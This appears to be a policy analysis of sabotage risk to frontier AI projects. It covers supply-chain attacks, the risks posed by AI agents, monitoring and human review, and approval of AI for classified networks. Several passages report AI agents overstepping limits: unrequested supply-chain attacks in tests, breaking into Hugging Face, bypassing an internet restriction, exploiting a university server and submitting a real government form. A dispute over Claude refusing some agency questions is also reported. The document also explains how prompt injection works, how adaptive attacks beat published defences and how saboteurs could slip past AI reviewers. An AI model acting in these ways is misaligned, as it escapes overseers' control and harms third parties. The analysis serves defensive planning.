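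The 0.01% is an assumption, and the true figure is probably rising. The security company Kaspersky detected 19,484 malicious packages in 2025, 37% more than in 2024, according to Business Standard's *Hackers target AI supply chains as stolen tokens fuel new cyber threat*. If the risk per package rose by the same proportion, the 18% would become 24%. But many of the packages Kaspersky counted may be fakes that hardly anyone installed, so the count is a poor measure of the risk from established packages.

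Real packages vary in risk, which helps a project that can tell which ones are riskiest. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 packages each carry a 0.9% risk and the rest carry 0.001%. The total is still about 18%, but replacing those 20 cuts it to about 2%, the same reduction as removing 1,800 packages if all 2,000 were equally risky. Identifying the 20 is hard. A package is a more attractive target if many important systems use it and a single overworked volunteer maintains it, but thousands of packages fit that description.

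Many dependencies can also be compromised together. In May 2026, attackers used a single maintainer's account to publish 639 malicious versions of 323 packages, most of them within 22 minutes (The Hacker News, *Mini Shai-Hulud Pushes Malicious AntV npm Packages via Compromised Maintainer Account*, 2026). A flaw in a registry can also expose many packages at once. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) describes one such flaw, found by the vendor Bloom Security, though exposure does not mean that attackers used the packages.

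Suppose the 2,000 packages belong to 100 accounts with 20 packages each, and each account has a 0.01% chance of being compromised. The chance of at least one malicious update drops from 18% to 1%, but an attack would deliver 20 malicious packages at once. The simple calculation therefore overstates the chance of an attack and understates its severity. An account that controls 300 popular packages is also worth far more effort to an attacker than an ordinary one.

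### How long malicious updates went unnoticed

The American company SolarWinds sold Orion, a program for managing networks. From March 2020, official updates to Orion contained a backdoor that the US government attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Up to 18,000 customers installed the updates, and the intruders then broke into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. The updates carried the company's genuine digital signature, so customers who checked it found nothing wrong. The security firm FireEye discovered the operation in December 2020 while investigating a theft of its own tools, after someone had registered an unfamiliar device on an employee's account.

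xz Utils is a small compression program that most versions of Linux include. A contributor with an assumed name spent more than two years winning the trust of its overworked volunteer maintainer. In February and March 2024 the contributor released versions that could have let an outsider control a great many machines. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the problem because logins on his test machine took about half a second too long. By then the malicious versions had reached only test editions of several Linux systems.

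Since then, attackers have targeted the tools that AI developers use. In August 2025 they released malicious versions of the build tool Nx that stole credentials and tried to use the AI coding assistants on victims' machines to look for more. Users noticed within hours. A month later, a self-copying program called Shai-Hulud infected more than 500 npm packages, according to CISA.

The best-documented case to reach AI developers began on May 11, 2026, when attackers took about six minutes to publish malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a popular collection of web-development tools. These were part of a wave of roughly 170 packages, which Hartman's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026) attributes to a group called TeamPCP. The wave also hit packages from the French AI developer Mistral AI and from Guardrails AI, whose software checks AI models' output (The Hacker News, *Mini Shai-Hulud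 Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages*, 2026). Researchers outside TanStack noticed the TanStack attack within about 20 minutes (InfoQ, 2026).

| Case | Reach | Time from first malicious release to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Up to 18,000 customers, of whom about 100 companies and nine US agencies suffered a further break-in | About nine months |
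| xz Utils, 2024 | Test editions of several Linux systems | About five weeks |
| TanStack, 2026 | 84 malicious versions of 42 packages | About 20 minutes |

The 2026 attackers wanted credentials from as many victims as possible, and their software copied itself from package to package, which is easy to notice. The quick discovery of that attack therefore doesn't show that discovery in general has become 20,000 times faster. A state that wanted to delay one AI project would have reason to be as quiet and selective as the SolarWinds intruders. The table also omits undiscovered operations.

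In all three cases someone outside the supplier raised the alarm, and for SolarWinds and xz Utils that was a user who noticed odd behavior on their own systems. Checking an update's origin would not have helped. The malicious TanStack packages carried valid provenance records (signed statements of where and how software was built) because the attackers had used TanStack's real release system. A researcher quoted in The Hacker News calls this a first for a self-copying npm attack.

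AI could also make quiet attacks easier. The xz attacker needed years to win over one volunteer, and AI agents could probably do much of that work on many projects at once. AISI found that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of simulated runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

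### What happened at OpenAI, and why cleaning up takes weeks

The TanStack attack reached two employees' devices at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malicious software took a limited number of credentials from the company's code repositories. Those repositories also held the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI, so the company replaced the certificates and gave Mac users until June 12 to update. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had altered its software or taken its intellectual property.

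After an earlier attack through the software library Axios, OpenAI had begun installing settings that make a computer refuse very new packages. The two devices had not yet received them. OpenAI had some of the best AI in the world at the time, but it was still vulnerable because it had not finished installing a simple rule.

The cleanup lasted much longer than the attack. OpenAI temporarily restricted its systems for releasing code and changed every credential in the affected repositories. Another victim, the software company Grafana Labs, finished its internal investigation on May 27, 16 days after the attack, and its outside auditors started work only in June, according to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026). These attackers wanted credentials rather than delay, but a saboteur could expect to cause the same weeks of checking.

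If a victim fails to replace stolen credentials, attackers can also use them to start another attack. A malicious package may disappear within minutes while stolen credentials stay usable for weeks or months, according to the security firm CloudSEK, cited in Business Standard. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in October 2026 attackers compromised LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to many companies' AI models, and spread malicious versions through its official distribution channels. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) traces the attack to a leaked key that nobody had revoked.

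Security products can carry the same risk. Hartman reports that the security vendor Checkmarx suffered its third compromise in three months when attackers altered one of its build-system plugins. A project that installs more security tools also adds more dependencies, often with wide access.

### Can AI remove the dependency?

A project with near-AGI might answer that it no longer needs outsiders. The simplest protection, which requires no AI, is to keep approved copies of packages on the project's own server, let its machines install only from there, and wait a week before approving anything new. That would have stopped the malicious TanStack packages, but not the SolarWinds or xz Utils compromises, which took more than a week to discover.

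Waiting also lengthens the patch gap. If a project takes 10 days to install each patch, as in the earlier example, waiting another week would raise the number of known, unpatched flaws at any time from about 33 to about 57. The project could exempt urgent security fixes, but that would give attackers a reason to disguise malicious updates as urgent. The server also becomes a target, like the package service that OpenAI's test agents took over in June 2026.

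Having AI review every update looks more promising. If each of the 2,000 packages has one update a month, the project must review 24,000 updates a year, which costs $120,000 at an assumed $5 each. A reviewer that wrongly flags 1% of harmless updates would raise about five false alarms a week, which a few people could investigate. If the reviewer also catches 90% of malicious updates, the yearly chance that one gets through falls from 18% to 2%, the same reduction as dropping 1,800 packages.

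A state could make that 90% much lower by testing a malicious update against every public model and changing it until none flags it, before releasing it. Amazon, which attributed a surge of attacks on open-source packages to a North Korean group, said that generative AI is already changing what malicious packages look like (Udinmwen, 2026, *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*). The leader's best defense here is an unreleased model, because the rival cannot practice against it. Even that model cannot review a cloud service, and commercial programs are harder to review without their source code.

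Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software does exactly what its specification requires, would give stronger assurance. A small program can check the proofs, so the project could have an AI write them without having to trust it. The obstacle has been the effort required. The 2009 verification of seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years for some 8,700 lines of code. At that rate, a program of half a million lines would take more than 1,100 person-years. AI may reduce this enormously, but someone still has to write a specification that rules out sabotage. Specifying that a program never reads memory it shouldn't is far easier than specifying that it never makes a trained model slightly worse.

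### The Bun port, and who checks rewritten code

AI has now been used to rewrite a large software package. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, July 2026) describes how one engineer, using up to about 64 copies of Claude at once, translated the 535,496 lines of Bun in 11 days in May 2026. Bun runs JavaScript programs, including Claude Code, and Rust is a programming language that prevents many memory errors automatically. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. At Anthropic's public prices, the AI would have cost about $165,000, or 31 cents a line.

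Sumner has an interest in the result because he used an Anthropic model and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. But Willison (2026), a programmer who examined the released version of Claude Code, confirmed that it contains the Rust version of Bun and concluded that millions of devices were running that version.

Three things checked the new code:

- Other copies of Claude. Two of them reviewed each change without seeing the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, with instructions to find reasons why it was wrong.
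- Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million separate checks and do not depend on the programming language. All of them passed on every type of computer before Sumner adopted the new version.
- Sumner himself, who read a lot of the code beside the original but could not have read a million new lines closely in 11 days.

The port still introduced 19 known regressions, cases where something that used to work stopped working. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. The team has fixed them, and the port also removed 128 older bugs. For ordinary software, that is a very good result. Using the same method on 2,000 packages averaging 5,000 lines would cost about $3 million for the AI and, at the same error rate, introduce about 350 regressions. But in training software, a slight numerical change could spoil a run without making any test fail.

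Sabotage is harder to check for than mistakes. Tests cover only behavior that somebody thought to test, so a malicious feature that stays inactive until a particular day would pass them. A line-by-line translation would leave out malicious code that an intruder added during the build, as with SolarWinds, but it could copy a malicious line in the source code. A model reviewing its own code would probably miss the same problems it missed when writing it. Having a second model from another developer review the code would help, as would having an engineer write new tests from a description of what the package should do.

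The AI then becomes the dependency. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, warned in a 1984 lecture that a corrupted compiler (a program that translates source code for a computer) could put hidden flaws into everything it built. Similarly, anyone who had tampered with a model that rewrites 2,000 packages could affect all of them. The project would be replacing many small risks outside its control with one large risk within it, which is probably an improvement if it guards the model closely.

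Some dependencies would remain. Bun still contains Google's encryption library, the SQLite database and the engine that runs JavaScript in Apple's Safari browser, and Sumner expects to keep using such libraries. Translating Linux's more than 30 million lines of code would cost roughly $9 million at Bun's rate, which a frontier project could afford. But nobody has a set of tests for Linux as complete as Bun's, and much of Linux exists to operate particular devices. Only chip makers fully understand the software inside their chips, and a project that rents its computing cannot rewrite the cloud company's control systems.

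Anthropic dealt with its dependence on Bun by buying it and then rewriting it. Buying a small supplier lets a project control who can publish updates to the original software, which it could not do by only rewriting its own copy.

Replacing an outside package with new code introduces new flaws. CSIS cites experts who warn that AI-written code introduces vulnerabilities in more than 10% of cases. A private rewrite also loses the help of outsiders who find and fix flaws in the public package. Rewriting therefore makes the most sense for small packages with few maintainers, since large public ones such as Linux get far more outside scrutiny than any single project could provide.

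### Can a state harden volunteers and suppliers it does not command?

A leading state can offer help to open-source maintainers, but it cannot give them orders. CSIS recommends that Congress fund security work in the open-source community and that companies share tools and expertise with it. Paying $200,000 a year to the maintainers of each of the 200 most important packages would cost $40 million a year, which is small next to the billions that a frontier project spends.

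Some maintainers would refuse a state's help, and others live in the rival state or would distrust money from any government's security services. More reports of flaws may even make things worse for maintainers, as the long queue of unrepaired findings from Project Glasswing suggests. The xz maintainer was already exhausted when strangers pressed him to share control. A state would help more by supplying tested repairs, with engineers to answer questions, than by reporting more flaws.

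Governments have more influence over commercial suppliers than over volunteers, because they can refuse to buy. CSIS suggests that frontier AI companies help set a security baseline for software the US government buys. If China led in AI, it could order its domestic suppliers more directly than Washington can, but it would have no more authority than Washington over a volunteer in Finland. Gekker and colleagues note that cost, organizational capacity and the work of fitting a fix into existing systems can delay its adoption. OpenAI's two unprotected devices are an example of such a delay at a well-funded company.

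### Does the trailing state depend on the same packages?

Developers everywhere download from the same registries, so a state that damaged a popular package indiscriminately would probably damage its own AI project too. This protects the leader only weakly, because the attacker can choose its targets. The SolarWinds intruders broke further into the networks of fewer than 1% of the customers that had installed their tampered update. The attacking state would also know which version to avoid, although its companies might attract attention if they all skipped a popular update.

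A state with no frontier AI project has even less reason to avoid attacking software that it and its rivals both use. North Korea has no such project, and its hackers already attack open-source packages.

The leader could use its AI to replace its riskiest outside packages with private versions. If the rival's models were not yet good enough to do the same, the rival would still be exposed to attacks through those packages, while the leader would not. The rival might then find this rewriting as provocative as other hardening.

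## Company reports and experiments: do AI agents inside a project open new ways to sabotage it?

A project that uses AI to replace outside packages relies more on the agents that write and check the new code. These agents already have access that an outside attacker would have to gain, so a rival that could mislead one might not need to break in.

### How much of the work agents already do

Anthropic's self-reported figures are the fullest. *When AI builds itself* says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026) gives the company's November figure as 90%. This may not be an increase, because Fortune (2026) quoted 70% to 90% in January, and a headline in The Decoder put the June figure above 90%.

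In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed regular reporting on how much of the research AI does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports the results. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Claude "led" 26% of AI research and development, meaning it did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. It did none of the work without human involvement.

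Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August the agents that employees direct worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports a ratio of 19 to one in Anthropic's research teams.

The one outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on 11 weeks of access to internal data. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR found that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that Anthropic's own AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot verify much of this. In a reply carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating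 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish stressed METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. That limits what a misled agent could damage without human involvement.

Companies outside the leading laboratories report that AI writes a much smaller share of their code. Microsoft's chief executive put the share at about 30% in April 2025, according to Fortune. The leading project therefore probably has the most to lose from an attack on its agents, and a trailing state that gives less of its work to agents is less exposed.

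### What agents add to the ways in

Agents need access to be useful, and a saboteur could exploit each kind.

| What agents do | Why it could help a saboteur | A limit the project can set |
|---|---|---|
| Read text from outside, such as web pages and error messages | Text written by a stranger can change what the agent does | Keep agents that read outside text apart from agents that can change important code |
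| Hold credentials | A misled agent already has permission, so its actions look legitimate | Issue credentials that cover one task and expire when it ends |
| Install software | A malicious package can arrive without any person choosing it | Allow installation only from approved copies |
| Change code in large amounts | One harmful change is hard to see among thousands | Require a person's approval for code that affects large training runs |

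Outside text is dangerous mainly because of prompt injection, in which an attacker puts text where an agent will read it and words it so that the agent treats it as an instruction from its user. Language models receive instructions and data as one stream of text and have no dependable way to keep them apart. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, list prompt injection among the serious security problems of AI models and expect systems that combine AI with ordinary software to bring new ones. Published success rates depend heavily on how hard the attacker tries. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in a web browser, with new safeguards, succeeded about 1% of the time, and added that no browser agent was immune. A month earlier, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities had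 tested 12 published defenses against prompt injection and related attacks. By adapting their attacks to each defense, they got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original tests of most of the defenses had found attack success rates near zero. Both results predate the models of 2026, which may resist better.

A low success rate offers less protection when many agents read the same text. If all 30,000 of Anthropic's agents read a page that misled one in a thousand, it would mislead about 30. In practice the number could be close to zero or close to 30,000, because the agents are mostly copies of a few models, and text that works on one copy will probably work on others. Employees are more varied, so a message that fools one may not fool the next. The similarity between agents also helps the defender, since a single fix protects every copy.

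A project also can't fully predict which outside text its agents will read. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* describes cases that Anthropic disclosed on October 9, 2026. In one, Claude Mythos Preview was using a university's online tool for a scientific task. When the tool returned an error, the model found a flaw in the website and ran its calculation on the university's server. In another, an unreleased model could not open a practice version of a government form and submitted the real one. Anthropic considers the harm slight, and no attacker was involved. But agents that improvise like this will sometimes visit sites that nobody planned for, including sites a rival controls.

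Security experts take the problem seriously. In the ranking by Gekker and colleagues, rules for what agents may do came third in importance, behind a deterrence strategy and the sharing of incident reports. Preparing for AI systems that attack the infrastructure they run on came fifth in cost-effectiveness. One author co-founded Watertight AI, which sells tools for overseeing agents, and a disclosure notes that the paper's advice on agents could help that business.

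### Can people still review the work?

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, but someone still has to read the code. A reviewer who used to spend five hours a week on colleagues' changes would now need 40.

Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck. Even for non-technical employees, reading everything their agents produce would take half the working week. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person. Staff are adjusting, and Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the share of sessions spent on setting up and supervising agents rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring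 2026. But a person with a queue of waiting agents has a reason to approve quickly, which helps a saboteur.

In a July 2026 study of 802 developers, He and co-authors found pull requests (proposed changes to code) at 2.09 times the baseline, while the rate at which developers reverted changes stayed flat. The flat revert rate is reassuring about ordinary mistakes, but if the developers' total reviewing time stayed the same, each change got less than half as much review time on average.

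The result is much weaker evidence about deliberate damage. Someone has to notice a bad change before anyone can revert it, and a saboteur would try to prevent that. Suppose developers revert 2% of changes and one change in 10,000 is malicious. The revert rate would be 2.01% if they caught every malicious change and 2% if they caught none. No study of realistic size could detect that difference.

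Anthropic's own measures have a similar weakness. Its staff have been correcting, redirecting or taking over from Claude less and less for a year, which could mean that Claude makes fewer mistakes, that people check less closely, or both. Another Claude model judges whether each session succeeded. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* repeats the caution of Wilmers and colleagues that more code is not necessarily better.

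AI can do some of the reviewing. At Anthropic an automated reviewer reads every proposed change, and the company estimates from past records that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the Claude website. Good engineers had missed those bugs, so this is an improvement. The reviewer would still have missed the other two-thirds, and none of those bugs had been disguised.

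If an automated reviewer catches a third of malicious changes and a human reviewer independently catches half, one malicious change in three gets through. A saboteur who tries three times has about a 70% chance of getting at least one change through, but also a 96% chance of having at least one caught. The risk of being caught deters less if nobody recognizes the caught change as sabotage. Reviewers look for errors and rarely ask about motive, and when an agent wrote the code, they will usually assume it made a mistake. A project could improve its odds of recognizing sabotage by checking what the agent had read before each serious error.

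### How doubt delays a project

AI agents' own behavior slowed frontier training in 2026, with no known involvement by a rival. OpenAI's two-week pause in August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, affected reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). On September 20, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got around a limit on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and said it would resume training only once it was confident in its added safeguards. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites.

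Anthropic responded more narrowly in October. ITmedia reports that the company cut internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its safeguards and monitoring worked.

In each case the developers stopped because they could not be sure what their models would do next. A saboteur who caused the same uncertainty would delay a project by weeks.

METR's estimates give a rough idea of how much progress such a pause would lose. Anthropic now progresses at twice last year's rate. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, a project that stopped trusting its agents but kept working would fall to about 1.2 times last year's rate. It would lose 40% of its current progress for each month of distrust, and a complete stop would lose all of it. The loss could be larger, because staff may not be able to take the work back quickly. One Anthropic employee had not written any code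 for about five months. Another remark in the same document describes days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

A rival could try to create this doubt by provoking real misbehavior, through text that the agents read, or by claiming to have planted a hidden fault, as Delaney suggests. How much delay a false claim causes depends on how fast the project can check it. Stopping to check makes sense if p × c × L is greater than T, where p is the probability that the fault is real, c is the chance that the check finds it, L is the delay the fault would cause if nobody found it, and T is the time the check takes. With c at 0.8 and L at six months, the thresholds are:

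| Time the check takes | Stop and check if the probability of a real fault is above |
|---|---|
| 2 days | about 1.4% |
| 2 weeks | about 10% |
| 11 weeks | about 53% |

The last row uses the length of METR's stay at Anthropic, although METR was measuring the speed of research, not looking for sabotage. A project that needs 11 weeks to examine a model would rationally ignore most warnings, including some true ones. If the check took two weeks, a rival could gain half a month by making a false claim that the project thought only slightly more than 10% likely to be true. A project that could check in two days would lose little to false claims and catch more real faults.

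The trick should get harder to repeat, because each false claim makes the next less believable. But a project that has learned to ignore claims may also ignore a true one. If the project publishes a rule about when it will pause, a rival can learn which behavior to provoke. Such rules also let outsiders hold a developer to its safety promises, so it would be better to keep them, limit each pause to the activity in doubt, as Anthropic did, and investigate whether something in the agent's input caused the behavior.

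The 2026 pauses don't show that a rumor alone would cause a pause, because OpenAI had records of what its agents had done and, for the July attack, an outside victim. A rival would need to produce evidence of similar quality, and fabricating it inside a well-monitored project could be nearly as hard as sabotaging the project.

Outside evaluators might shorten the period of doubt after an incident. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes plans to give them access comparable to an employee's, so they could judge whether one was an isolated failure. Evaluators who already knew the systems might do this in days, while newcomers would need weeks. The arrangement is voluntary, and the companies decide what evaluators see. Anthropic's first choice, Accenture, is already its business partner, which makes it less credible as an independent judge. Giving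 evaluators access also increases the number of people who could sabotage the systems.

### What agents do for the defense, and which effect is larger

The same Anthropic document describes an agent shortening a delay. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and a little background, and in about two hours it traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days. The case shows that a single wrong setting can stop a large part of a project, which a saboteur would notice too. It also shows that an agent can reduce the damage, at least when the fault causes obvious crashes.

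Agents don't take bribes, and they can also be confined in ways that no employee would accept. Mint reports that every action by Anthropic's agents passes through a monitor before it takes effect. The monitor checked more than a billion decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in the month. A project can also limit an agent's access to what its current task requires, run the same task on two separate machines and compare the results, or restart an agent from a clean state every hour.

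A separate system flags about 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, reach a human. This is a sensible use of reviewers' limited time if the AI doing the sorting picks the right 50. If it has the same blind spots as the agents it monitors, or is misled by the same text that misled an agent, a serious case may never reach a person. As with rewritten code, using a model from a second developer would help.

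The evidence so far suggests that agents make a leading project easier to delay. The documented losses are weeks of training, while the clearest documented gain is two days saved on one crash. This comparison is crude, because developers publicize dramatic incidents but rarely report the many small faults their agents prevent, and because some of OpenAI's trouble began in hacking tests run with reduced safeguards. Still, the measured benefits all involve accidental faults, so they don't show that agents catch deliberate, hidden damage.

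Stricter limits could change this even if the models don't improve, but they slow the agents down. Based on METR's estimates, limits that removed a quarter of the agents' contribution would cut the pace of research from 2 units to 1.8. That 10% loss equals 1.2 months a year, more than twice as long as the August pause. A project would therefore do well to start with limits that hardly slow anyone, such as approved package lists and credentials that expire, and to require human approval only for the code and data used in its largest training runs.

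## Government rules and audits: can AI defenses be used on classified and air-gapped networks?

A government that ran a frontier AI project could do more than restrict its agents. It could move the largest training runs, and the code behind them, onto an air-gapped network, one physically separated from the internet and from less trusted networks. Governments already isolate the networks that carry their secrets, though some of these have guarded links to other networks. Isolation would keep out most attackers, but it would also delay bringing in the newest AI for defense.

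### What isolation protects against

An air gap rules out the attacks that a rival can easily try from its own territory. An attack has to get in another way, such as through an employee, a contractor's device or a software update. An intruder who gets in is also cut off from outside help, including large models running elsewhere.

An air gap, like a limit on outgoing data, hinders theft more than sabotage, because a saboteur's software only has to get in and run the instructions it came with. In 2008 a flash drive plugged into a US military laptop in the Middle East brought malicious software into the Pentagon's classified networks, and removing it took about 14 months.

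Isolated networks can also be weak inside. According to CSIS, Anthropic's Mythos was reportedly able to breach the US government's most sensitive classified systems in "hours". CSIS gives no details, and the testers may well have started from inside. If so, the result is weak evidence about how well air gaps keep intruders out, but it suggests that an intruder who crossed one would find many unrepaired flaws.

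### Authorization

Before a US agency can use any system, a senior official must accept the risk of running it by signing an authorization to operate (ATO). A federal security law requires this, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote the process. According to a practitioners' guide cited by FedTech (2025), an initial authorization takes six months to three years and sometimes costs more than $1.5 million per system.

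These figures are estimates, and better ones may not exist. For the CSET study *Outpaced*, Carroll (2026) searched public and internal government records for data on approval times and found no benchmarks for the whole process or any stage of it. Published estimates differ partly because they use different start and end points.

Carroll also explains that an ATO covers the people, procedures and technology used for a specific mission, so the same software needs a separate ATO for a different mission. A model approved for summarizing intelligence reports would therefore need another approval before it could look for intruders.

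Each model update can restart part of the approval work, because a new model replaces all the weights and may behave differently at every task, whereas a fix to ordinary software may change only a few lines. GPT-6.2 Astra came out ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra. If releases kept that pace and each approval took six months, a network would always be two or three releases behind.

A former intelligence officer told Carroll that critical software fixes were "sitting on the shelf" while they waited for approval. The officer believed that civilians had died because of the delays.

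### Transfer, hardware, staff and logs

Copying two terabytes of model weights onto an air-gapped network would take only about four and a half hours over a one-way link that carries a gigabit per second. American rules require approved equipment for links between networks of different classification, and the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the requirements. Checking the weights is harder than copying them, because no scanner can find a hidden behavior in them the way it finds known malicious software in a file. A developer's signature can at least confirm that nobody changed the weights on the way.

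The model then needs advanced chips inside the network. An ordinary ministry may have very few, and it cannot rent more for a busy week. A frontier AI project has an unusual advantage if its training cluster is already on the air-gapped network. Using 5% of the cluster for defense would slow research slightly, as in the earlier example.

The engineers who install and maintain the model need security clearances. In 2004 Congress set a goal of completing most clearances in an average of 60 days. Twenty years later a typical new top-secret clearance took roughly eight months. Technical skill is scarce even without that requirement. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reports in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) that officials had trouble finding AI experts to evaluate suppliers' proposals. Gekker and colleagues list vetting suited to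 AI work among their priorities.

An AI that looks for intruders also needs records of what happens on the network. GAO found in 2023 that 20 of 23 civilian agencies had not met the government's requirements for keeping such records. On classified networks, staff may see only what their job requires, but an AI that connected events across the whole network would need access to every log. A spy who gained control of it would learn about every part of the project at once.

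### A repair that arrives late

Suppose commercial networks patch a flaw by day 3. Attackers study the public patch and learn to exploit the flaw by day 7. The isolated network installs the patch on day 30, so it is exposed for 23 days, though only to an attacker who can reach it.

| Situation | Attackers ready | Repair installed | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | Day 7 | Day 30 | 23 |
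| AI helps attackers study the repair faster | Day 4 | Day 30 | 26 |
| Approval is faster | Day 7 | Day 10 | 3 |
| Both | Day 4 | Day 10 | 6 |

The defender's delay matters much more here than the attacker's speed. If there were 100 relevant repairs a month and each flaw stayed exposed for 23 days, about 77 publicly known flaws would be open at any time.

Isolation is still worthwhile only if it makes the network much harder to reach. A connected network that installs repairs on day 10 is exposed for 3 days. The isolated network is exposed for nearly eight times as long, so it is safer only if an attacker's daily chance of reaching the flaw is less than about an eighth as high. A good air gap should lower the chance that much for a distant attacker, but not for an insider or for software already planted inside, and against those threats the isolated network is less safe.

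Thirty days is a plausible time for a well-run network to fix a high-risk flaw. FedRAMP, the US program that approves cloud services for agencies, has traditionally given suppliers that long. Older audits found much longer delays. In 2018 the Pentagon's inspector general visited five sites that handled missile-defense data and found known flaws unrepaired at three, including one dating from 1990. The same year, GAO described a weapons program that had fixed only 1 of 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment. These audits show how bad delays can get, but they are eight years old and cover too few sites to establish a typical delay.

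### Which models have reached classified networks

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to adopt AI models much faster. His strategy memo (Department of War, 2026) calls for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release and makes this a main criterion for buying them. It also sets up a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not written into law.

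The public record does not show whether the Pentagon is meeting that target on classified networks:

| Model or supplier | Network | What is known about timing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, through Microsoft | Isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies | May 2024, about 14 months after public release |
| Claude | Classified US government networks | By June 2024, according to Anthropic |
| OpenAI's o3 | A Los Alamos supercomputer, later moved to a classified network | 2025, within months of public release |
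| Mythos Preview | NSA, network not stated | Reportedly in use by May 1, 2026, 24 days after Anthropic announced it |
| Eight suppliers, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX | Secret and higher | Agreements announced May 1, 2026, with no dates for use |
| ChatGPT Mil | Sensitive but unclassified | August 31, 2026 |

*US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, describes reported uses of Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. In July 2025 Anthropic was one of four companies to win Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each. Claude reached classified users partly through Maven, a set of military tools from the software company Palantir, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Some of the contracts were still unfinished when the Pentagon announced its agreements with the eight firms.

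The official announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists the agreements' purposes as combining data, understanding a situation and helping commanders decide. It does not mention using AI to find flaws in the classified networks or watch them for intruders. A model that drafts plans on a network does not protect it, though the Pentagon may also use AI for those two defensive tasks without announcing it.

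ChatGPT Mil shows how long approval can take even for unclassified work. Konkel and Kelley's *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (2026) reported that, in June, OpenAI expected it on the Pentagon's AI platform in "early July". It arrived about eight weeks later. Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026) quotes a former official as saying that such models need security testing involving the NSA and the agency that runs the Pentagon's networks.

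The NSA's reported use of Mythos is the most encouraging example for defenders. If the report is right, an agency with its own experts and a strong reason to hurry got the best cyber model in less than a month. But the agency also attacks foreign networks, and nobody has said publicly whether it uses the model for defense, offense or both.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Hegseth's memo also required AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". Anthropic asked for exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, for which it considered current models too unreliable. After the talks failed, President Trump told federal agencies on February 27, 2026, to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk. He signed the formal decision on March 3, relying on two laws.

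The courts have split over the two designations. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that one was unlawful and was retaliation for Anthropic's public statements (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

The government told the appeals court that Claude had refused to answer some researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority thought it reasonable to worry that a model might refuse to cooperate during an operation, whether or not Anthropic meant any harm. The dissenting judge would have required evidence of malice.

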